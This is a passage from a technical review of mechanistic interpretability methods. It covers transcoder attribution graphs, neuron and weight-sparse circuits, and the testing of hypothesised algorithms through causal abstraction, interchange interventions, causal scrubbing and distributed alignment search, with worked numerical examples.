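Such features can be useful without a complete circuit. Marks and colleagues studied a profession classifier trained on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person inspected the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

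### Replacing the MLP blocks

SAEs describe the activations between a model's computations but don't replace the computations themselves. A feature that enters an MLP block affects later features through thousands of neurons, so the edges between them are only approximations. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it replaces the MLP block's computation by predicting the block's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

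Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues, used the Haiku transcoders to study nine of that model's behaviours.

Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder gives a replacement model, whose errors build up from layer to layer. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

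A local replacement model adapts the replacement model to a single prompt. It adds back, as a constant, the part of each MLP output that the transcoder missed, and it holds the attention patterns and layer normalisation denominators at the values recorded on that prompt. Every activation and logit for that prompt then matches the original model exactly.

The resulting graph, called an attribution graph, has nodes for the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where their values come from. Each graph applies to a single prompt, since the active features, errors and attention patterns differ between prompts.

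### Edges as linear effects

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ dₛ,ₗᵀ Jₗ eₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ,ₗ is the direction that s writes to the MLP output of layer l, and eₜ is the direction that t reads. The sum runs over the layers from that of s to the last one before t. The matrix Jₗ combines all routes from the stream at layer l to the stream where t reads it, through attention heads and residual connections but not through other MLP features. With attention and normalisation fixed, these routes are all linear.

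Suppose the stream has two numbers at each position. Feature s is active at 4 and writes the direction (1, 0) to its own layer only. Feature t is at a later token, in a later layer, and reads the direction (2, 1). One attention head connects them. It gives the earlier token an attention weight of 0.5 and turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), so (0.3, 0.4) arrives at the later token. Normalisation divides by 2, which leaves (0.15, 0.2). Then

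w(s→t) = 2 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5

A(s→t) = 4 × 0.5 = 2

If the later token's embedding contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total input to t, including the 2 from s, is 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3. If t's threshold is 1.5, t is active. Setting s to 0 would lower the input to 1 and switch t off. The incoming edges add up exactly to t's input because they measure effects on that input before the threshold applies.

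### From attribution to intervention in circuit-tracer

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public implementation in May of that year. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the library, which works with transcoders that other researchers have already trained. Its basic use takes a few lines:

```python
model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
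graph = attribute(model, prompt)
logits, features = model.feature_intervention(prompt, [(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)])
```

The first line loads a model with its transcoders. The second calculates the edges for the most likely next tokens. By default it uses the top ten, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. Each feature takes one backward pass. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the command-line version includes at most 7,500 features.

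An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm, which comes from Ameisen and colleagues, takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node to sum to 1. In the example, the inputs of 2, 1.5 and −0.5 give t shares of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The influence of a node is the sum over all its routes to the output, where each route counts as the product of its shares. Suppose t supplies 60% of the input to the answer's logit and s directly supplies another 10%. The influence of s is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. If A is the matrix of all the shares, one calculation gives every influence at once:

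A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The default thresholds keep the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence, and then the most influential edges among them, up to 98%. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Higher thresholds produce graphs that explain more but are harder to read. On one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 0.8 left 55 nodes and 0.95 left 236. Because the algorithm ignores signs, a node can score highly even when its positive and negative routes cancel. The thresholds belong in any description of the graph because they vary. The example in Hanna and colleagues' paper uses an edge threshold of 0.95 instead of the default 0.98.

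People then label the remaining features and group similar ones into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. On the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Hanna and colleagues found a group of features for Texas in Gemma-2 2B, which suggests that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. (The chart of these results words the prompt slightly differently.)

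The third line of code changes one feature. The four numbers are the layer, the token position, the feature's index and its new value. These are not enough to reproduce an experiment:

| What to state | Dallas experiment |
|---|---|
| Model and transcoders | Gemma-2 2B; cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features |
| Features, by layer and index | Those in the Texas and California groups |
| Token position | "Dallas" |
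| New values | Texas × −4; California × 10 |
| Type of patching and range of layers | Constrained, layers 16 to 21 |
| Attention | Fixed, if the experiment follows Ameisen and colleagues |

A feature index identifies a feature only within a particular set of transcoders, because another dictionary would have a different feature at the same index. It would be easy to use the wrong transcoders with the public graph for the Dallas prompt. Hanna and colleagues report using a dictionary of 2.5 million features, almost 100,000 per layer, but every feature index in the graph they link to is below 16,384, so the graph seems to come from a smaller dictionary. The order of the numbers can also cause mistakes, because the graph labels one Texas feature `20_15589_9`, for layer 20, feature 15,589 and position 9, whereas the intervention puts the position before the feature.

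The type of patching matters because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers. Simply adding its extra contribution at each one could count part of the effect twice, because the model's own MLP blocks in later layers already respond to what the feature wrote in earlier ones. Constrained patching calculates the changed MLP outputs for a chosen range of layers once and holds them fixed, so the model can respond only after that range. Iterative patching also recomputes the features within the range. This includes more of the effect, but errors can accumulate as activations pass repeatedly through the transcoder. The library uses iterative patching by default.

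Holding attention fixed can also change the result. In the example with s and t, doubling s from 4 to 8 raises the input to t from 3 to 5 if the attention weight stays at 0.5. If the model instead recomputes its attention and the weight rises to 0.9, w(s→t) becomes 0.9 and the input to t is 8 × 0.9 + 1 = 8.2, provided nothing else changes.

### Does the original model respond as predicted?

The local replacement model matches the original exactly on its prompt by construction, so the match doesn't show that the two work in the same way. Suppose the MLP block in layer 1 outputs 2 and the block in layer 2 copies it. A cross-layer feature in layer 1 can write both 2s itself, so the transcoder makes no error. If a researcher sets the first block's output to 0, the original model's second block also outputs 0, but the feature's contribution to layer 2 is still 2.

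Something like this probably happens in practice. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contains a long chain of features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce one another. The cross-layer version merges the Copenhagen features into layer 1, which makes the graph simpler but hides the chain. Predictions from the graph are therefore hypotheses that researchers have to test in the original model.

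Ameisen and colleagues ran several such tests. They removed features one at a time from the 18-layer model and measured how much later features changed. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between these changes and the influences in the graph averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also made the same interventions in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects differed more than their directions. They kept attention fixed in the original model here, so the agreement could be worse with attention running normally.

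Some experiments are almost certain to confirm an edge. If attention is fixed and constrained patching is applied up to the target's layer, changing s must change t as the edge predicts, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Effects beyond t are a better test of the graph. If the graph also has an edge from t to the answer, changing s should change the answer too.

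Many of these further effects did occur. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph of Haiku contained separate routes for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

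The tests were also fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and reported results for the range of layers with the largest effect. Switching features off was often not enough to change the model's answer, so they set them to negative values, which the features never take in normal operation. They attribute this to mechanisms that their features only partly capture. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the main routes in a graph than for the value of any single edge.

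### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. An induction head supplies "Sally", but their graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" raised the logit for "Sally", not that it had followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

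They suggest explaining attention through pairs of features. The stream vectors at the two tokens are both sums over features, so a head's attention score has one term for every pair of features, one from each token. If 100 features are active at each token, there are 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of tokens. Hanna and colleagues point to a later paper by Kamath and colleagues, *Tracing attention computation* (2025), which addresses the gap by including SAEs trained on attention outputs or the residual stream. When Hanna and colleagues described circuit-tracer in November 2025, tracing attention patterns was still a planned addition.

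Error nodes can hide just as much. On a request for malware written in jumbled letters, almost every node at the jumbled tokens was an error, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusing. Inactive features don't appear in the graph at all, even when their absence matters. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To find out why the model answers a question, a researcher has to know why these features are off, which usually means comparing the prompt with a second one.

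The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. This makes it hard to combine graphs from different prompts into one account of a task.

One way around that problem is to calculate a virtual weight for each pair of features from the direction one writes and the direction the other reads, since this doesn't depend on the prompt. But with millions of features sharing one stream, many pairs have large weights by accident and are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They reduce it by adjusting the weights to favor pairs that are often active together, although this tends to lose connections in which one feature keeps another inactive.

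*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates one graph per task from recorded activations. The method predicts each feature from earlier ones by linear regression, with a penalty that sets weak connections to zero. It needs no interventions, and on a benchmark of components with known circuits it was about as accurate as gradient-based methods and used much less computation. However, its edges are statistical dependencies, and the paper doesn't present them as causal effects. As with the recorded activations of the toy network, an edge can be misleading if the regression omits a common cause.

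### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Training a dictionary may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B can be as small as circuits of SAE features. They argue that earlier comparisons, such as that of Marks and colleagues, should have used an MLP block's hidden units instead of the coordinates of its output. The model applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which gives each unit its own role, but nothing similar distinguishes the individual output coordinates. On the same subject-verb agreement tasks, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

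The rest of the gap closed when they changed how they scored the nodes. Their method, RelP, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient computed in a linear version of the model. As in an attribution graph, RelP holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed. It also fixes part of the nonlinear function in each MLP block and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. For 3 × 4 = 12, activation times gradient would credit each factor with 12, or 24 in total, and halving brings the total back to 12. RelP needs one backward pass, while the averaged gradients in their experiments needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and the model lost nearly all its performance without them.

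Neuron circuits don't need error nodes, because the neurons are part of the model itself. The SAE circuits in the comparison could include error nodes, so a lack of them doesn't explain the result. Edges were less sparse than nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

They also traced the question about Dallas in a chat version of the same model. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like those that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoders, including one for Texas and one for producing a capital. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer in five of the six cases. Scaling a single neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, made the model name the state instead of its capital on most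 of 50 similar questions. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions, we can't conclude that the other 234 matter less.

Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons, setting every neuron below a threshold to zero, and found that the transcoders did better on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison omitted the simplest alternative, which is to use the same tracing method on the neurons without removing any. Until someone tests this on the same prompts and model, it is unclear how much the transcoders add.

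### Training a model with few weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes an approach that changes the model itself. OpenAI researchers trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Training also kept about three-quarters of the activations at zero.

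The graph then follows directly from the weights. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to a single number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight. The smallest possible MLP circuit is a neuron that reads one number and writes one number, which gives three nodes and two edges. An ordinary transformer would have far too many edges to follow under this definition.

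The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For every task, they trained a mask that switches nodes on or off and looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a set level of performance. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well overall.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. At the opening mark, one MLP neuron detects the quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key, to determine where to attend, and the second as its value, which it copies to the end of the string. The graph therefore includes how the head determines where to attend, which attribution graphs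 leave out. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so there are few other connections to check, even outside this task.

Another circuit, which closes nested lists, let the researchers predict a mistake. A head estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. This average shrinks as a list gets longer, so they expected the model to lose track of the depth in long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

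These sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. To try to extend the method to ordinary models, they trained a sparse model together with a dense one and added "bridges", which translate activations between the two before every attention layer and MLP block. The bridges can convert a change to one node in the sparse model into a change in the dense model's activations. These results are preliminary. Like a transcoder, the sparse model is only a stand-in for the dense one, so its circuits have to pass the same kind of test in the dense model.

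## How is a circuit matched to a hypothesised algorithm?

A circuit's nodes and edges show which parts of the model matter. An account of what those parts compute, such as how the sparse model chooses the quotation mark that closes a string, is a separate claim with its own graph. The nodes of this second graph are the variables of an algorithm, such as "type of opening mark", and each edge shows that the algorithm uses one variable to compute another.

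A circuit can contain the right parts and still have the wrong labels. A faithfulness test can't detect this, because its score depends only on which parts are in the circuit. Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret its nodes. Others start from a candidate algorithm and search the model for its variables, an approach that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Either way, they have to state which part of the model corresponds to each variable, and then test that claim.

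### Alignment maps

An alignment map specifies how a model's internal values correspond to the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines it as a partition of the model's internal values together with a set of functions. The partition gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of values and puts the remaining values in a group that matches no variable. Each function converts the values in one group into a value of the matching variable.

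*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network in which one variable needs two units. Part of the network checks whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are equal, using units that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Equal inputs set both units to 0, the inputs (1, 0) set them to (1, 0), and the inputs (0, 1) set them to (0, 1). The variable "x₁ equals x₂" therefore corresponds to both units, and the function that maps their values to the variable returns "true" if the two values are the same. Two different states of the network map to "false", because the algorithm does not depend on which input was larger.

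The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if it predicts the effects of interventions as well as the ordinary outputs. Formally,

τ(result of N under i) = result of A under ω(i)

where N is the network, A is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on one or more groups of values. The map τ applies the alignment map's functions to the network's values, and ω translates the intervention on the network into one on the matching variables. The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω can translate.

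Geiger and colleagues point out that the algorithm's graph can have far fewer edges than the network's. For example, the part of the network that corresponds to a + b may also receive c, as long as no later part of the network uses c from there.

### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The researcher also suspects that location L in the network holds S. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base, but replaces S with the value it has on the source. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the value at L with the value it has on the source, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

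With the base (1, 2, 3), the network and the algorithm both output 6. On the source (4, 5, 6), S is 9, so the algorithm with the swapped value gives 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also output 12 when it runs on (1, 2, 3) with its activation at L taken from (4, 5, 6). This intervention on the network is ordinary patching with an activation from another input, but the algorithm predicts the exact output, whereas many patching experiments only measure how far a score falls.

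The output of a failed swap gives some indication of what L does hold:

| What later parts read from L | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

The table also shows that one successful swap proves little. Every digit of (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the matching digit of the base, so any pair of digits would produce the expected 12. The source (4, 6, 9) gives a different output for each pair.

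A failed swap is evidence against this particular match between S and L, but the network might still compute a + b elsewhere or across more units than the researcher replaced. In the tiny network with an unused unit, described at the start, the information is present but the swap fails.

To establish the abstraction for all digits, Geiger and colleagues require the outputs to agree for every pair of base and source inputs. The 1,000 possible inputs make a million pairs, and the location of c needs the same test. For language models, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats IIA as a graded measure of abstraction because real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly.

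An IIA above zero is not necessarily evidence for the algorithm. If the researcher draws digits at random, the unused unit scores 6.7%, because a + b is sometimes the same in both inputs. A location that holds all three digits scores 10%, because c is sometimes the same. On tasks with two possible answers, guessing scores about 50%. Pairs in which the base and source are identical measure only the network's ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes. Researchers who report IIA should therefore also state how they chose the pairs and what score a wrong location would get.

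Even a perfect score doesn't show where the addition happens. If L holds a and b as two separate numbers, copying both gives the right answer for every pair, although the network adds them only later. Swapping just the part of L that holds a would reveal this.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The data came from an algorithm that works through the sentences phrase by phrase. One model, based on BERT, was 88% accurate, and its internal vectors partly matched the algorithm's variables. The other, a recurrent network, was 46% accurate and showed no such match.

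*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) used interchange interventions to test a hypothesised algorithm in 18 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The algorithm has two variables, a context and a request. In one task, the context is a short story and the request is a question about it, such as which city it takes place in. The researchers took the residual stream at the last token, in a middle layer, from a prompt that asks for the city, and inserted it into a run on a different story with a different question. If the stream carries the request but not the answer, the model should name the city in the second story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the probability of the predicted answer was more than 70% of the probability the model normally gives the correct answer. The datasets allowed this test because any question could go with any story,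 and different questions about a story always had different answers.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced another test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) defines a hypothesis as a graph of the model, a graph of the interpretation, and a map from the nodes of the interpretation to nodes of the model. The researcher may rewrite the model's graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new graph computes the same function on the dataset. Every edge in the interpretation must also exist in the model's graph, which causal abstraction doesn't require.

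This map matches nodes but doesn't translate their values. Two inputs are equivalent at a node if the interpretation computes the same value there for both. If L holds a + b, then (1, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 8) are equivalent at L, since both sums are 3. Replacing the network's activation at L on (1, 2, 3) with the one from (3, 0, 8) should therefore still give an output of 6. Parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out shouldn't matter, so they can take values from any input.

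Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output. A scrubbed run on (1, 2, 3) could go as follows:

1. For L, choose an input with the same a + b, such as (3, 0, 8).
2. For the first digit that L reads, choose any input that starts with 3, such as (3, 5, 1).
3. For the second digit, choose any input with 0 in the middle, such as (9, 0, 2).
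4. For the location of c, choose any input that ends in 3, such as (6, 6, 3).
5. For everything else, choose inputs at random.

L then receives 3 and 0, and the output should be 3 + 3 = 6. Each route through the model needs its own input, so the procedure uses the unrolled tree from the discussion of path patching. After many such runs, the researcher compares the model's average performance with and without scrubbing.

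An interchange intervention tests whether changing a variable has the predicted effect. Causal scrubbing tests, for the whole model at once, whether the output stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Each can therefore miss errors that the other finds.

Interchange interventions can miss gaps in a hypothesis. A swap at L leaves the rest of the network running normally, so it can succeed even if the researcher doesn't know where the network stores c. Under causal scrubbing, a hypothesis that omitted the location of c would fail, because the value of c would come from a random input.

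Causal scrubbing can pass a hypothesis that includes irrelevant parts. In the tiny network, the output copies the second unit, which holds the total, and ignores the other two. Suppose the hypothesis is that the output adds the sum in the first unit to the third number in the third unit, and that the second unit is also relevant. Scrubbing replaces each unit's value only with values from inputs that give that unit the same value, so the output stays at 6 and the hypothesis passes. Under this hypothesis, an interchange intervention on the first unit should change the output to 12, but the output stays at 6.

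A very detailed hypothesis is also hard to reject. Under the hypothesis that a node holds the entire input, for example, no other input is equivalent at that node, so scrubbing changes nothing. Comparing averages can also let errors in opposite directions cancel. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. They recommend starting with broad claims and watching the score as the claims become more specific. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reports applying the method to a small language model's induction mechanism and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

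### When a variable is a direction

So far, S has had its own location. Suppose instead that L has two units, holding S + 2c and 2S − c, and that the network computes its output as 0.6 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. This equals S + c, so the network adds correctly, but neither unit holds S. On the base (1, 2, 3), S and c are both 3. On the source (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and c is 6.

| Swap | First unit | Second unit | Output |
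|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| First unit | 21 | 3 | 13.2 |
| Second unit | 9 | 12 | 7.8 |
| Both units | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| Direction (1, 2) | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Only the last swap gives 12. It works because the first unit plus twice the second equals 5S, whatever c is. Replacing that combination while keeping the perpendicular one fixed changes S from 3 to 9 without affecting c.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns such directions. The swap is

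h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

where h is the vector at the chosen location, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. The training procedure, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) summarises, keeps the network's weights frozen. It performs many swaps, uses the algorithm's outputs as the correct answers, and adjusts R by gradient descent to make the network give those answers. The other directions hold whatever the variable doesn't account for. The researcher has to choose the algorithm, the location and the number of directions beforehand.

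As well as a location, the part of the MIB competition that deals with variables requires such an alignment to include a trained function that converts the model's vector into new coordinates, its inverse, and the indices of the coordinates that hold the variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers and datasets, DAS had an IIA of 94% for the answer to a multiple-choice question but only 54% for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The hypothesised algorithm, which uses a carry, may be wrong, or DAS may be too restricted to find the variable.

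### Can a flexible map fit any algorithm?

A more flexible map might raise low scores, but a sufficiently flexible one might also produce the predicted answers by itself. DAS only rotates the coordinates, which assumes that the model stores each variable linearly. Causal abstraction also allows nonlinear one-to-one maps, and there is evidence that models store some information nonlinearly.

Matching a physical system to a computation is an old problem in philosophy. According to early accounts, a system carries out a computation if some mapping links its states to those of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount how "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too lenient.

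*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this objection for neural networks. If the map can be any one-to-one function in each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The proof assumes that no two inputs produce the same vector in any layer, and that for every layer and every possible output, some vector in that layer leads to that output. It also assumes that the set of inputs is countable and that the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps.

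The first two assumptions explain most of the result. Since each vector identifies its input, the map can compute the algorithm's variables from the vector. After a swap, the map can return a vector that makes the network output the predicted answer. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to be able to produce every answer.

Experiments showed that such maps can be learned in practice. For the IOI task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, this algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem. Flexible maps also removed the differences between layers that researchers use to locate a variable. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third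 layer than in earlier ones, but nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three.

One reply is that a real correspondence should generalise. When the training and test prompts contained different names, the nonlinear map had a low IIA on the test prompts. But the maps did work on new prompts with names from the training set, so an ordinary test set may not reveal the problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best studied alongside generalisation and prediction.

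Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In a language model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the IOI task, whereas that of a large nonlinear map was almost perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear maps but say they can't justify the preference formally. The IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may learn part of the task too.

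The competition results are hard to interpret for the same reason. One team raised the average IIA of DAS for a city's country from 58% to 70% in Llama-3.1 by adding nonlinear functions during training. The organisers warn that the map itself may have learned the variable, and they ask for more controls.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps are not safe either. It uses a deliberately absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A simplified version of the example needs only two numbers. The first is −3 for a masculine subject and 3 for a feminine one, and no later part of the model uses it. The second is −1 for every singular subject, and the model outputs a plural verb if this number is positive.

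"The man next to the counter" then gives (−3, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1). A swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1) adds 3, half of the difference of 6, to both numbers in the first vector. The vector becomes (0, 2), so the model continues with "are" instead of "is". The swap confirms the absurd algorithm, although gender has no influence on the verb when the model runs normally. The map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that controls the output.

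The researchers found maps of this kind in real models by allowing each map to rotate the vector and then apply any invertible linear function to two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb. In Llama-3.1 8B, it gave a match for the carried 1, which rotations alone had failed to find.

To check whether the model uses the two-dimensional space found for the carry, the researchers removed it. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average. About 45% of two-digit additions involve a carry from the ones digits, so a model that depended on this space should make far more mistakes without it. The researchers note that other components may have compensated, so the result is strong evidence but not proof that the model does not depend on the space. A map of the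 space supports the same conclusion. For subject-verb number agreement, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry, however, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer.

Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar illusion, in which one of the two directions has no effect on the output. Others replied that a real variable can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. For example, the direction (1, 2) in the adding network represents S correctly, even though part of any movement along it has no effect on the output. Finding that an alignment uses ignored directions is therefore not enough to reject it.

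A high IIA is much stronger evidence if the same kind of map fails on a model with random weights and the learned map works on prompts with new content. These checks don't cover every case, since the diagonal swap would work equally well with new nouns. Removing the subspace can help in that case, if the intact model performs the task.

### Models with a known algorithm

Nobody knows the correct alignment for an ordinary language model, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Researchers therefore build models around a chosen algorithm. Tan and colleagues describe the usual process, in which someone writes a program in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to those of a transformer, and the Tracr compiler turns it into transformer weights.

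The earlier comparison of search methods used a program that computes the proportion of x's. It first marks each token as 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to each position. For "x a x", the marks are 1, 0, 1 and the proportions are 1, 0.5 and 0.67. An MLP block can compute the marks and an attention head can average them. Since the compiler assigns each step to a component, it produces the alignment map along with the weights.

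Compiled weights look very different from those of trained models, so a method that works on compiled models may fail on trained ones. InterpBench therefore uses the compiled model as a guide for training a new transformer, using strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). SIIT keeps the map fixed and trains the network's weights to satisfy it, whereas DAS learns the map for a fixed network.

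For the program that counts x's, the researcher might assign the marks to the MLP block in the first layer, the average to one head in the second layer, and nothing to the remaining components. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

- wrong outputs on ordinary inputs;
- outputs that differ from the program's after a swap in a component that has a counterpart;
- any change in the output after a swap in a component that has none.

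If the base is "x a x" and the source is "a a a", swapping the marks should change all three proportions to 0. Swapping an unassigned head should leave them at 1, 0.5 and 0.67. The last penalty makes the training "strict". Without it, the network could meet the other two requirements while unassigned components still influenced the output.

The resulting model has more realistic weights and a circuit that researchers can use to score search methods. But training encourages the alignment and doesn't guarantee it, so researchers have to check each model afterwards. Tan and colleagues trained models for 30 further programs and kept only the eight that passed their check. These models are still small and perform artificial tasks.

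The same technique can produce many different networks that implement one algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting duplicates. They made 100 network variants of each program, with different architectures and weights, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

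Accuracy therefore can't show which algorithm a network uses, but its internal vectors provide some evidence. Sun and Toneva scored how hard it is to tell two programs' networks apart by measuring how well a linear map could convert one network's vectors into another's. The score was high for networks with the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Researchers can make this comparison without a hypothesis about the algorithm, but it doesn't identify the algorithm.

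## How much does the choice of graph decide which circuit is found?

A search for a circuit takes a graph, a set of clean and corrupted inputs, replacement values and a metric, and returns some of the graph's edges. It can't return anything the graph leaves out, so the choice of nodes and edges limits which circuits it can find. But two searches on the same graph can also return different circuits, because they score the edges differently or test them in a different order. Researchers have found two circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small that share only 96 edges, though each has more than 1,100.

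### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one by one by putting the corrupted value on the edge and running the model. It removes the edge permanently if

D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

where G is the full model, H is the graph that remains so far, D is the distance between their outputs (usually the KL divergence), and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Otherwise, the edge stays.

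On the toy network, D can be the distance from the clean output of 12. With τ = 3, the search goes as follows:

| Edge tested | Output without it | Distance before | Distance after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to output | 3 | 0 | 9 | Keep |
| A to output | 10 | 0 | 2 | Remove |
| x to output | 9 | 2 | 3 | Remove |
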